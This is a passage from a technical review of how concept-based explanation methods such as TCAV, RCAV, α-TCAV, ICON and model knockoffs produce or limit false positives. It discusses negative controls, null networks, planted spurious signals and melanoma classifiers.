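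Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used dog pictures throughout, instead of pictures of each class. The score for sharks is therefore the share of dog pictures in which a small push towards "dog" raises the probability of "great white shark". It doesn't measure whether the concept affects the recognition of sharks. 50% may also be the wrong reference value. If the push raises the raw outputs for dog breeds and leaves the output for sharks unchanged, the shark probability falls, so a class whose raw output is unaffected by the concept would score below 50%.

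The high scores for primates are ambiguous. The network may use some of the same features for monkeys and dogs, such as fur, or the vector may represent furry animals in general. Primate scores rose less with vectors that gave each feature the same weight everywhere in the picture, so how the vector was trained probably contributed. A researcher who saw the scores and then excluded primates as "related" would make the method look more accurate than it is. In several late layers, even the dog breeds did not stand out, so TCAV failed its positive control there.

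A smaller experiment in *E-TCAV* tested stripes on several animals, including zebras, tigers, leopards and lions. Lions seem to be a nearly ideal control. They have plain coats but live in the same grassland as zebras, and photographers tend to frame them in the same way, so background and framing should affect both classes similarly. The paper does not treat lions as a control, and it reports p-values averaged across classes and layers in the ImageNet tests.

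| Network | Average p-value, standard linear classifier | Average p-value, pattern-based vector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Inception v3 | 0.055 | 0.000 |

If the network ignored stripes for lions and the test worked properly, the p-values for lions should average about 0.5. Assuming the four named classes have equal weight, the overall average would then be at least 0.125 even if the other three classes had p-values of zero, but all six averages are lower. For Inception v3 with pattern-based vectors, the average is below 0.0005, so the average for lions must be below 0.002. Stripes were therefore significant for lions as well.

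*E-TCAV* presents low p-values as an advantage of pattern-based vectors, but the low p-values for lions may be false positives. They may also be correct, because treating stripes as evidence against lions helps a network distinguish lions from tigers. Scores for classes that resemble zebras are more likely to share the zebra score's errors, but also more likely to depend on stripes.

A researcher can also create controls from a list of matching concepts and classes by pairing each concept with a different class. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) assigns 41 concepts to 17 ImageNet classes to compare real and computer-generated concept pictures. Pairing every concept with every other class on the list gives 656 mismatched pairs. Some of these, such as grass and fountain pen, seem safe, but others are plainly related, such as wood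 and electric guitar or metal and fountain pen. The original list matches "grandfather" with tench, a freshwater fish, presumably because many photographs of tench show an angler holding one. Someone relying on intuition could easily have chosen that pair as a negative control.

Some of the matched pairs are also unreliable as positive controls. With real concept pictures, TCAV scores averaged 0.925 for stripes on zebras and 0.939 for spots on dalmatians, over two layers in each of four networks. But "dotted" averaged only 0.166 for dalmatians, and "woven" 0.048 for overskirts. These two concepts seem to make the networks less likely to predict the classes that the list pairs them with, though the concept vectors may be faulty.

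### A worked design for "striped"

A researcher could test for false positives with Captum's striped textures and random ImageNet photographs. Captum's instructions say to keep the random photographs separate from the zebra pictures used for testing. The researcher should also keep them separate from the pictures of every control class.

The researcher starts with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and writes down the exclusion rules before calculating any TCAV scores. Two people look at 50 training pictures of each class and exclude the class if more than two pictures show stripes on the object or prominently in the background. This removes zebras and tigers, and probably window shades. The researcher then excludes any class that the network often confuses with one of these striped classes, which should remove lions. It also makes sense to drop classes that the network recognises less than 70% of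 the time, since errors would make their scores hard to interpret. Finally, the researcher shuffles the remaining classes using a published random seed.

The next step is to edit images to check that stripes do not affect these classes. The 2026 framework removed concepts from pictures, such as the spots from a dalmatian and the steeple from a church. Here the researcher instead paints stripes onto the object, leaving its outline and surroundings unchanged. Because any edit may disturb the network, the researcher also makes a second version of each picture, using an irregular pattern with the same colours and contrast. The difference in the network's raw output between the two versions estimates the effect of the stripes.

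The researcher should show that the control class's effect is smaller than a limit set beforehand, because a non-significant difference could just mean that the sample was too small to detect a real effect. Suppose that replacing the stripes on zebras with the irregular pattern lowers the zebra output by 4, and the limit is 5% of that, or 0.2. With 50 pictures of a control class, and effects that have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 90% confidence interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the average, so the class passes if its average effect is within about 0.06 of zero. The researcher removes failing classes before running TCAV and reports how many there were. A weakness of this check is that the network may respond in unusual ways to an unusual picture, such as a striped golf ball.

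The researcher can test whether framing could affect a control class by cropping its pictures so that the object fills the frame and measuring the change in the model's output. Classes with a large change are the most useful for detecting a vector that has captured framing, so it would be best to report their false-positive rate separately.

Zebras serve as the positive control if the edited pictures confirm that the network uses their stripes. The researcher runs TCAV on zebras first and chooses one layer where TCAV detects the effect and scores do not saturate. The researcher tests all negative-control classes at that layer with the same vectors, number of pictures and significance test. A significant result for one of these classes counts as a false positive even if stripes have a tiny real effect on the class, within the limit, because a user would read a score near 1 as strong dependence.

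The number of control classes determines how precisely the researcher can estimate the false-positive rate. The table shows the 95% confidence interval if 5% of the classes give a false positive and the tests are independent.

| Control classes | False positives | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1% to 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1% to 7.6% |

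About 200 classes would therefore be enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%, though only just. But all the tests use the same striped vectors, and a single contaminated set could cause false positives in many classes at once. If the results for any two classes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ classes provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

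independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 200 classes are worth about 18, and no number of extra classes could raise this above 20. An estimate for TCAV in general would need more concepts as well as more classes. Ten concepts with 20 control classes each also make 200 tests, but with the same correlation within each concept and none between concepts, they would be worth about 103 independent tests.

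## Tests on models known not to use the concept

Researchers can't be certain that a network doesn't use the concept to recognize a control class, however carefully they choose the class. They can avoid this doubt by testing the explanation method on a network that had no chance to learn the link between the concept and the class, but the method's false-positive rate may not be the same on the network they want to explain.

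### Untrained networks

The simplest choice for this test is a network with random weights. Pfau and colleagues warned that concept vectors are often less accurate in such a network, but they report no results for one.

Another complication is that a random network's outputs still change when its input changes. Suppose that painting stripes onto 100 pictures raises the "zebra" output by 0.001 in 95 of them. If dependence means the effect of changing the concept in the picture, this output does depend on stripes, very slightly, and a TCAV score of 0.95 would have the direction right. The researcher knows only that the network has not learned to use stripes. But most users take a high score as evidence of learned use, so for their purposes a significant result is still a false alarm. TCAV would probably give many false alarms, since even a perfect stripe vector would score exactly 0 or 1 for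 every class at a saturated layer.

Untrained networks became a common check on explanations through work on saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the true labels.

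Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both checks. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Maps from Guided BackProp also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original map. Someone who only looked at the pictures could have mistaken these maps for real explanations.

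Adebayo and colleagues did not test TCAV, and passing their checks would not show that it avoids false positives. A method passes if its explanation changes when the network changes. For example, the TCAV score of stripes for zebras might fall from 1 in the trained network to 0 in a random one. This is the largest possible change, so TCAV would pass. But the score of 0 would also be a false positive, because it means that stripes count against zebras in every picture.

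*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows why random networks can produce convincing explanations. It studies sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a concept. They have a language model describe a direction from passages in which it is active, then test whether a language model can use the description to identify the words that activate it.

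Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained original. The scores fell almost to chance only when they replaced the numerical code for each word with new random noise every time the word occurred. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer models had also found a clear difference between trained and random models.

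A random network responds to the same word in much the same way each time, which is enough to give it directions that can be described. In the random copies, many directions responded to a single word, such as "small" or "tasks", while directions in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. An image network with random weights may likewise give similar activations to pictures with similar textures, so a linear classifier could find a fairly accurate direction for stripes. The description scores are not false-positive rates, because they measure how well a label fits a direction, not whether an output depends on that direction.

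The results also depend on how the weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model than its initial weights did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), which repeated the 2018 checks, likewise notes that the randomisation technique affects the outcome. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how networks change during training, treats plausible explanations of random networks as a reason to question saliency maps and sparse autoencoders.

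*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that seemed to detect activity in a dead fish. The researcher computes a statistic $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the real network, for example how far a TCAV score lies from 0.5, and the same statistic $T_b$ for each of $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

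$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the p-value fraction keeps the p-value above zero and the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level. It also means that with 18 networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. A single test needs at least 19 networks, and 15 tests with a Bonferroni correction need at least 299. In a saturated layer all the networks tie, and the p-value is 1.

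Unlike shuffling the concept labels, as in Pfau and colleagues' permutation test, randomising the network keeps the concept pictures together, along with any framing or brightness they share. If those shared features give the striped vector an extreme score in almost any network, the null distribution will contain similar scores, and the trained network's score will not stand out. But if the trained network has learned to associate framing with zebras, random networks will lack that association, and a vector that encodes framing can still seem significant.

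### A planted signal that the network ignores

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used fully trained networks instead of random weights, and checked directly that the networks ignored a particular signal. The tasks were judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

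To make a network rely on the tag, the researchers added it to the training pictures of one class, such as children before puberty. They then measured this reliance with a spurious score. They added the tag to untagged pictures that the network had not assigned to that class, and the score was the share that the network then assigned to the class. They classified a network as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. They trained five networks of each kind.

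The spurious score is a counterfactual measurement on the network itself, which Pfau and colleagues did not have for sharks and aprons. But a score below 0.1 does not rule out small effects. Suppose a tag raises the "pre-puberty" output by 0.1 in every X-ray but changes the predicted class in only 5% of them. The network would count as normal, yet an accurate vector for the tag could have a TCAV score near 1. Whether that is a false positive depends on how large an effect must be to count as dependence.

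To measure false alarms, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures with the signal to both normal and spurious networks and compared the explanations. If the explanations look alike, a user may conclude that the normal network relies on the signal. For saliency methods, they measured the similarity of the maps on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. When the signal was the tag, the similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 across four methods and three tasks. The normal networks' maps also scored between 0.41 and 0.81 when compared with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The maps therefore tended to highlight the tag even when the network ignored it, although large blank areas in both maps may account for some of the similarity.

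For TCAV, the researchers trained each concept vector 100 times and compared the distributions of concept rankings with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. TCAV detected a network's reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those signals specifically, but it performed poorly on the blur. Scores for other concepts, such as wrist bones, did not show that anything was wrong with a spurious network.

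They conclude that TCAV is less susceptible to false positives than the saliency methods, but their results are hard to interpret. In the false-alarm comparison, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference. By the measure's definition, this would mean that normal and spurious networks had similar explanations, which would indicate a false alarm. They interpret the same result as evidence that normal networks did not rely on the signals, so the test may have compared something else. In either case, a non-significant difference does not prove that two distributions are equal, and they report no rate of significant TCAV results on normal networks. The paper is therefore weak evidence against the 100% rate on sharks and aprons.

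The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
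| SmoothGrad (a saliency method) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had received the warning and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the spurious network. The normal network is more relevant to false alarms. For that network, the medians were the same with TCAV as with no explanation, 4 without the warning and 3 with it, so TCAV did not seem to make people distrust a sound network. However, half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and medians on a five-point scale can hide a lot of disagreement.

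### Melanoma classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses

A melanoma classifier usually has only two classes, melanoma and benign, so there is no unrelated class to use as a control. Rahman and colleagues used unrelated models instead. Their main method for finding out which features of a mole make a classifier predict melanoma was a counterfactual audit. They trained an image generator to increase or decrease seven features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular pigmentation or visible blood vessels, and measured how each change affected the classifier's raw output. They compared the audit with two versions of TCAV, their own and Captum's, and with a regression of the classifier's output on estimated concept scores for real photographs.

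Their null classifier was trained on shuffled diagnoses, but like the others it started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so it could still represent colours and textures. This may overcome Pfau and colleagues' objection to untrained networks. Captum's accuracy figures could not be used to confirm this, because the version used in the study reports about 50% for every concept vector, even when the two groups of pictures are perfectly separable.

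For each method, the table compares the largest effect on the null classifier with the median of the largest effects on seven real melanoma classifiers. Before the first run, the researchers set a limit of 0.25 on the ratio of the null classifier's effect to that median. The last column gives the results for 16 positive controls whose training target was known.

| Method | Ratio on raw outputs | Ratio adjusted for output spread | Positive controls passed |
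|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 0.023 | 0.47 | 16 of 16 |
| Regression on concept scores | 0.025 | 0.45 | 16 of 16 |
| TCAV, own version | 0.834 | 0.834 | 11 of 16 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0 of 3 tested |

TCAV does far worse than the other methods in the first column of ratios, but much of the gap is due to scale. Dividing all of a classifier's raw outputs by 20 would shrink the effects in the audit by the same factor but leave the TCAV scores unchanged. The null classifier had learned little, and its outputs on real photographs had a standard deviation of only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. Its largest effect in the audit was 0.091, which is small in absolute terms but about three quarters of that standard deviation. When the researchers divided each effect by the spread of the classifier's outputs, no method met the limit. They made this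 adjustment after seeing the results and concluded that a single null classifier could not rank the methods.

TCAV's ratio has its own scale problem. The researchers defined the effect as a concept's average score minus the average score of random vectors. If random vectors average 0.5, the effect cannot exceed 0.5 in either direction. At a saturated layer, any vector whose sign stays the same across runs reaches this maximum, in a null classifier as easily as in a real one, so the ratio will be close to 1 almost regardless of what the classifiers have learned. The ratio was 0.90 for the last layers and 0.65 for the middle layers. The middle-layer figure is better evidence against TCAV, and it is still well above the limit.

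The random vectors may have added a further error. The researchers obtained them by comparing one fixed random set of pictures with other random sets. At a saturated layer, accidental features of the fixed set can move the random vectors' average score far from 0.5. If that average were 0.2, the measured effects of all seven concepts would increase by 0.3, and a concept that averaged 0.5 would seem to have a sizeable effect.

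### What 18 null classifiers revealed

Rahman and colleagues then trained 17 more classifiers, each with a different shuffle of the diagnoses. The standard deviations of their outputs ranged from 0.05 to 1.97. In the audit, 11 of the 18 null classifiers would have met the original limit on raw outputs and seven would not have, so the verdict on the audit depended on which one the researchers happened to train first.

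TCAV was not run on the 17 later classifiers, so its ratio of 0.83 comes from a single null network. The last layers would probably give a high ratio in many of the other networks too, because of saturation. There is no such reason to expect agreement in the middle layers, and the ratio of 0.65 might be quite different in another network.

The extra classifiers also revealed errors in the audit's own statistics. Its significance test found a significant positive effect in 13% of the combinations of null classifier, concept and type of starting image, but a test at the 5% level should do so at most about 2.5% of the time. The test treated each series of generated pictures as independent evidence, although all of them had passed through one network. TCAV's t-test has a similar flaw when it treats 500 runs on one network as independent. The audit's rule for passing a positive control was also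 too lenient. It would have accepted four of the 18 null classifiers as pigmentation detectors and one as a detector of pigment networks, another feature on the dermatologists' checklist.

These effects may have been real. Shuffling the diagnoses removes any real link between pigmentation and melanoma, but the classifier's output may still rise when a mole becomes darker. In 11 of the 18 null classifiers, pigmentation had a larger effect than any other feature. With enough generated pictures, even a weak response becomes statistically significant. The researchers therefore compared the sizes of the effects in the melanoma and null classifiers. In units of output spread, pigmentation had an average effect of 1.01 in six melanoma classifiers, and 95% of the null classifiers had effects below 0.88. Blood vessels also had a larger average effect than in 95% of the null classifiers, but only two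 of the six melanoma classifiers exceeded that threshold individually. The researchers had too few null classifiers for a test at the 5% level.

How a null classifier is trained probably matters too. Rahman and colleagues stopped training when performance on a separate set of pictures, also with shuffled labels, no longer improved, so training did little to push most of their null classifiers towards confident predictions. In their 2018 checks, Adebayo and colleagues instead trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels, which requires confident predictions on the training pictures. The two kinds of network could have quite different sensitivities, but no comparison seems to have been published for TCAV.

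Rahman and colleagues also made a set of null models that took less computation, by attaching 300 random final layers to networks trained on ImageNet. TCAV would be easy to run on these because the concept vectors stay the same and only the sensitivities have to be recomputed. At the last layer every score would be 0 or 1, but the cosine between the concept vector and the class weights would still be informative. If a real classifier's cosine were no larger than those of most random final layers, a score of 1 would be no evidence that it had learned to use the concept.

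None of these null models can reveal an error that depends on what the real classifier learned. Suppose that photographs of melanomas often include a ruler and that a classifier has learned to use rulers. If the pictures chosen to show irregular pigmentation also tend to include rulers, TCAV may wrongly indicate that the classifier uses pigmentation. A classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses would not have learned to associate rulers with melanoma, so its TCAV scores may not show the error. In a classifier with many classes, an unrelated class could reveal the error if its output also responds to rulers.

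### How a positive control misled the researchers

The known answer for a positive control can be wrong. Rahman and colleagues first trained a classifier to detect blue-whitish veil, a hazy blue area in some melanomas. They had no expert labels for most of the photographs, so they used a separate network to estimate how much veil each one showed. The quarter of the photographs with the highest estimates formed one class, and the quarter with the lowest formed the other.

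Only 41 of the 33,126 photographs had an estimated veil of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the top quarter consisted mostly of photographs without a veil. The two classes differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in estimated veil, but by 1.22 in blood vessels and by 1.12 in the opposite direction in pigment network. The classifier could therefore separate the classes better by blood vessels or pigment network than by the veil it was supposed to detect.

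In the audit, adding either blood vessels or pigmentation raised this classifier's output by 4.9, while adding veil raised it by only 1.2. The audit failed under the rule the researchers had set beforehand, although it had probably described the classifier correctly. The generator also had trouble adding veil without changing other features. TCAV passed the same control because its veil pictures came from the same estimates and differed from the rest in the same unintended ways, and the researchers describe this pass as circular.

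The researchers then built better controls for four of the concepts. They paired each photograph that had a high estimate of the target feature with one that had a low estimate, the same diagnosis and similar estimates for the other six features. The paired groups differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target feature and by no more than 0.16 in any other. For each concept, the researchers trained four classifiers: three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches.

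The audit identified the right feature in all 16 classifiers. To pass with TCAV, the target had to have the highest average score and differ significantly from random vectors in at least six of eight settings. The settings combined two layers with different picture sets. TCAV passed for 11 classifiers, all ResNet-50 networks. It failed for all four vision transformers and for one ResNet-50 trained on pigmentation.

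The failures on vision transformers may come partly from how the researchers applied TCAV. They trained the concept vectors on activations averaged over all positions in the sequence, but a standard vision transformer makes its prediction from a single extra position. At the last block, only that position affects the output, and the average may not represent it well. Half of the settings used the last block, and failures in those settings would be enough to fail the test.

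TCAV therefore missed real effects and also gave a large effect on the null classifier. Its results also varied when the researchers retrained a classifier of the same design from a different random starting point. The new pattern of TCAV effects had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the old one, compared with 0.88 for the audit. If the effects mainly reflected what the classifiers had learned from the photographs, more of them should have survived retraining. The regression was even more stable, at 0.98, but its results differed from the audit's on the real melanoma classifiers, so stability does not show which method is right.

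### Textured clothing and altered tissue slides

Pfau and colleagues also built two data sets in which they could change a concept and measure the effect. The first uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They replaced the surface of each item with a texture, giving spirals to T-shirts, zigzags to other shirts, and dots and stripes to the remaining classes. A network trained on these pictures can use the textures to identify the clothes. The researchers blended a small amount of zigzag into the spirals on a T-shirt and measured how much the prediction changed.

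The second data set uses CAMELYON16, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes. The contrast of cancerous tissue was raised in the training images so that the network could learn to treat contrast as a sign of cancer. The test changed the contrast of each image by 3%, which is almost invisible, and again recorded the change in the prediction.

In both cases they checked whether RCAV and TCAV could predict which individual images would change most. Their main measure is the share of image pairs a method orders correctly, where guessing gives 50%. On the clothing, RCAV ordered 64% of pairs correctly and TCAV 53%. On the tissue images, RCAV ordered 92% correctly and TCAV 45% in the main comparison, but that comparison uses the earliest of the four layers in their appendix, the layer where TCAV did worst.

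| Layer of Inception v3, from early to late | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

At the three later layers, TCAV was clearly better than guessing but behind RCAV. On the clothing, RCAV worked well only at two neighbouring layers and found nothing at the others. The researchers attribute this to how the network represents textures. When they changed the texture of many items, the activations did not all move in the same direction, so no single vector could describe the change well.

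These benchmarks do not measure false alarms, because the researchers designed the training data so that the networks would use the concepts. A method can also rank images correctly by a concept's effect and still be wrong about whether the class depends on the concept overall. Suppose a concept changes the output by −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 in four images, and a method overestimates each change by 0.03. Its estimates are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. The order is correct, but the share of positive effects is 1 when it should be 0.5. Pfau and colleagues checked for this kind of error in RCAV and found that when it predicted no effect, the measured effect was also close to zero.

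A researcher could turn either data set into a test for false positives by giving every class the same mixture of textures, or by raising the contrast of half the cancerous and half the healthy images. The concept would then carry no information about the class, and the researcher could edit the test images to confirm that the network ignored it. This check would be much stronger evidence that the network ignores a concept than the judgement that sharks have nothing to do with texture. The version of the Elements data set in which all colours, shapes and textures are equally common works in a similar way.

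Such a test would still leave out a problem that ordinary users of TCAV face, which is that concept pictures from a separate collection can bring in correlated features. The ImageNet textures came from a separate collection. For the clothing and tissue data, Pfau and colleagues took their concept pictures from the same collection as the test images, so both had the same framing and background. A method could therefore do well on the clothing without being tested on those correlated features.

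## Methods that limit false positives, and what they miss

TCAV's false positives have several causes, and researchers have proposed separate fixes for unstable signs, correlated concepts and testing many concepts at once. They have tested only some of these fixes on cases where the concept was known to have no effect.

### Smoothing the count of signs

TCAV counts a picture as 1 if its sensitivity $S$ is positive and as 0 otherwise. *α-TCAV*, from May 2026, replaces this count with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and averages the result over the class. A sensitivity of zero then counts as 0.5, and only a sensitivity far from zero counts as nearly 0 or 1. $\alpha$ sets how steeply the value rises from 0 to 1 as sensitivity increases. A very large $\alpha$ gives the ordinary TCAV score, and a very small one gives 0.5 for everything.

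The paper chooses $\alpha$ by treating the estimated sensitivity $S$ as the true value plus normally distributed noise from the random choice of training pictures, with standard error $\tau$. If positive and negative values are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true sensitivity is positive is $\Phi(S/\tau)$. Setting $\alpha=1/\tau$ for each picture therefore turns the score into that probability.

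Suppose a picture's estimated sensitivity is one standard error above zero. With a single vector, TCAV counts it as 1, which is overconfident because the probability that the sensitivity is positive is only 84%. Splitting the same training pictures into ten batches and training a vector on each makes each vector noisier and more likely to get the sign wrong. With $s$ batches, the expected average count is $\Phi\big(1/\sqrt{s-1}\big)$, or 0.63 for ten, which is underconfident. A user who prefers this cautious value can get it from one vector by setting $\alpha=1/(\tau\sqrt{s-1})$. For a picture with no true sensitivity, the single-vector value has about a third less variance than the average over batches.

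The paper tested these scores on bird photographs with a ResNet-18, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the training pictures in each setting. Ordinary TCAV scores varied most between redraws, and the cautious smoothed scores varied least. But smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so if TCAV ranks an irrelevant concept above a relevant one, the smoothed score will usually do the same.

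The true sensitivity was known to be zero only in simulated data. For the birds, the right answer came from another concept vector trained on more data, not from a class or network known to ignore the attribute. The formulas suggest what would happen with a negative-control class. If only linear steps follow the layer, every picture has the same sensitivity and the same standard error. If the true sensitivity is also zero, the probability score for the whole class is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it would fall below 0.2 or above 0.8 in 40% of runs. An ordinary TCAV score would always be 0 or 1. The cautious version for five batches would fall outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8 in about 9% of runs.

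A tiny but real sensitivity can still produce a high score if there are enough training pictures. With a sensitivity of 0.0001 and a standard error of 0.0005, the probability score is about 0.58. A hundred times as many training pictures would cut the standard error to 0.00005 and raise the score to 0.98, because the score measures confidence in the sign of the effect, not its size. Smoothing doesn't fix the t-test against 0.5 either. If the average stays the same and the variance falls by a third, $t$ rises by 22%, so a small constant bias becomes significant sooner.

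### Scoring correlated concepts together

A network that recognises a condition from a patient's sex may also seem to use income, only because income is correlated with sex. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that such false positives are unavoidable when a method scores each concept separately. Their method scores all concepts together and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains.

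The user needs one collection of pictures with labels for every concept, so there is no separate collection of texture photographs with its own framing. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rescale each unit's activations and each concept's labels to the same mean and spread, and add the true class as a further variable.
2. Find the weighted sum of units and the weighted sum of concepts that have the largest covariance with each other, with both sets of weights scaled to length one. This is partial least squares, a standard technique for relating two large sets of variables.
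3. Subtract what this pair of sums explains and look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. For each weighted sum of units, rank the concepts by their squared weights and add them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the concepts before it left unexplained.

The importance of concept $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}\sum_i \lVert\gamma_i\rVert^2\,\Delta_{i,k},$$

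where $\mathrm{Var}(H)$ is the layer's total variance, $\Delta_{i,k}$ is the variance credited to the concept in step 4 for pair $i$, and $\gamma_i$ measures how strongly the layer's units follow that pair. The importances and the unexplained share add up to 1.

The order in which concepts enter in step 4 affects how much variance each one gets. Suppose a weighted sum of units exactly tracks whether a microscope lens is in the picture, and the presence of a timestamp has a correlation of 0.9 with the presence of the lens. If the lens enters first, it gets all the variance and the timestamp gets none. If the timestamp enters first, it gets 81%. Giving shared variance to the concept with the larger weight avoids many false positives, but it can also hide a weaker concept that the network does use.

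Rane and colleagues tested ICON by generating simple images and training 90 networks. Of the 100 concepts in their pool, 85 had no influence on the images, so their correct importance was zero. Some of these irrelevant concepts were correlated with concepts that did influence the images. The test also included linear probes, which score a concept by how accurately a linear classifier can detect it in a layer. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON still made errors. On a scale from 0 (the importances match the true ones) to 1 (complete disagreement), it scored 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each.

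Another test used a VGG16 network trained on photographs of skin lesions in which no microscope lens was visible. The test sets had lenses added to some of the melanoma photographs, and the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always gave the lens less than 1% of the total importance, whereas the linear probe gave it up to 12%. TCAV's scores stayed high and fluctuated. In a similar test with timestamps, which none of the networks had seen in training, ICON again stayed below 1%, while TCAV's share varied between 0.5% and 11%.

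As a positive control, the researchers trained nine more networks on data in which 10% to 90% of the melanomas had a lens. ICON's share for the lens rose from about 0 in the clean network to 43% at the raw outputs, and the part of the accuracy that depended on the lens rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. ICON therefore detected a real dependence as well as avoiding false ones, which is stronger evidence than a low false-positive rate alone.

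The comparison with TCAV has weaknesses. The percentages are shares among 18 variables, so if TCAV saturated for all 18, the lens would get an even share of 5.6% whatever the network had learned. The researchers also inferred from the clean network's training data that it did not depend on the lens. But a lens darkens the edge of a picture, and a network could respond to that darkening even if no lens appeared in its training data.

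ICON does not measure concept sensitivity either. A concept can explain variance in a layer because the network responds to an unlisted feature that occurs with it. Listing more concepts reduces this risk, but about 80% or more of the variance in the hidden layers of the skin-lesion networks remained unexplained. Some of this variance may come from missing concepts and some from concepts that the network represents non-linearly.

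### Controlling errors across many concepts

ICON reports shares of variance and does not control how often irrelevant concepts appear important. Two earlier papers proposed methods with guaranteed limits on such errors. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, aim to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant concepts among those a method selects. At a rate of 10%, a user who gets 20 concepts should expect about two of them to be irrelevant.

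Their method gives each concept a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other concepts but contains no further information about the class. A regression then predicts the class label from both the concepts and the copies. For concept $j$, let $W_j$ be the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient. If the concept is irrelevant, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values indicates how many large positive ones are due to chance. For a target rate $q$, the method selects every concept with $W_j\ge t$, using the smallest positive $t$ for which

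$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q .$$

The numerator is at least 1, so with a target of 10% the method selects either at least ten concepts or none. It would have selected none of the three textures in the shark test, so it could not have given a false positive or found a real effect there.

The null hypothesis for concept $j$ is $\beta_j=0$, where

$$\beta=\mathbb E[zz^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E[zY],$$

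$z$ is the list of concept values and $Y$ is the class label. In other words, the concept has no weight in the best linear prediction of the label from all the concepts. The guarantee assumes that a linear model relates the label to the concepts, that the matrix $\mathbb E[zz^\top]$ is positive definite, and that exchanging any concepts with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The user also has to make the copies without looking at the labels. In practice the copies often meet the exchange condition only approximately.

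Because $Y$ is the true label, the test does not show whether an existing network uses the concept. Rulers might help predict melanoma in a set of photographs even if a particular network does not use them.

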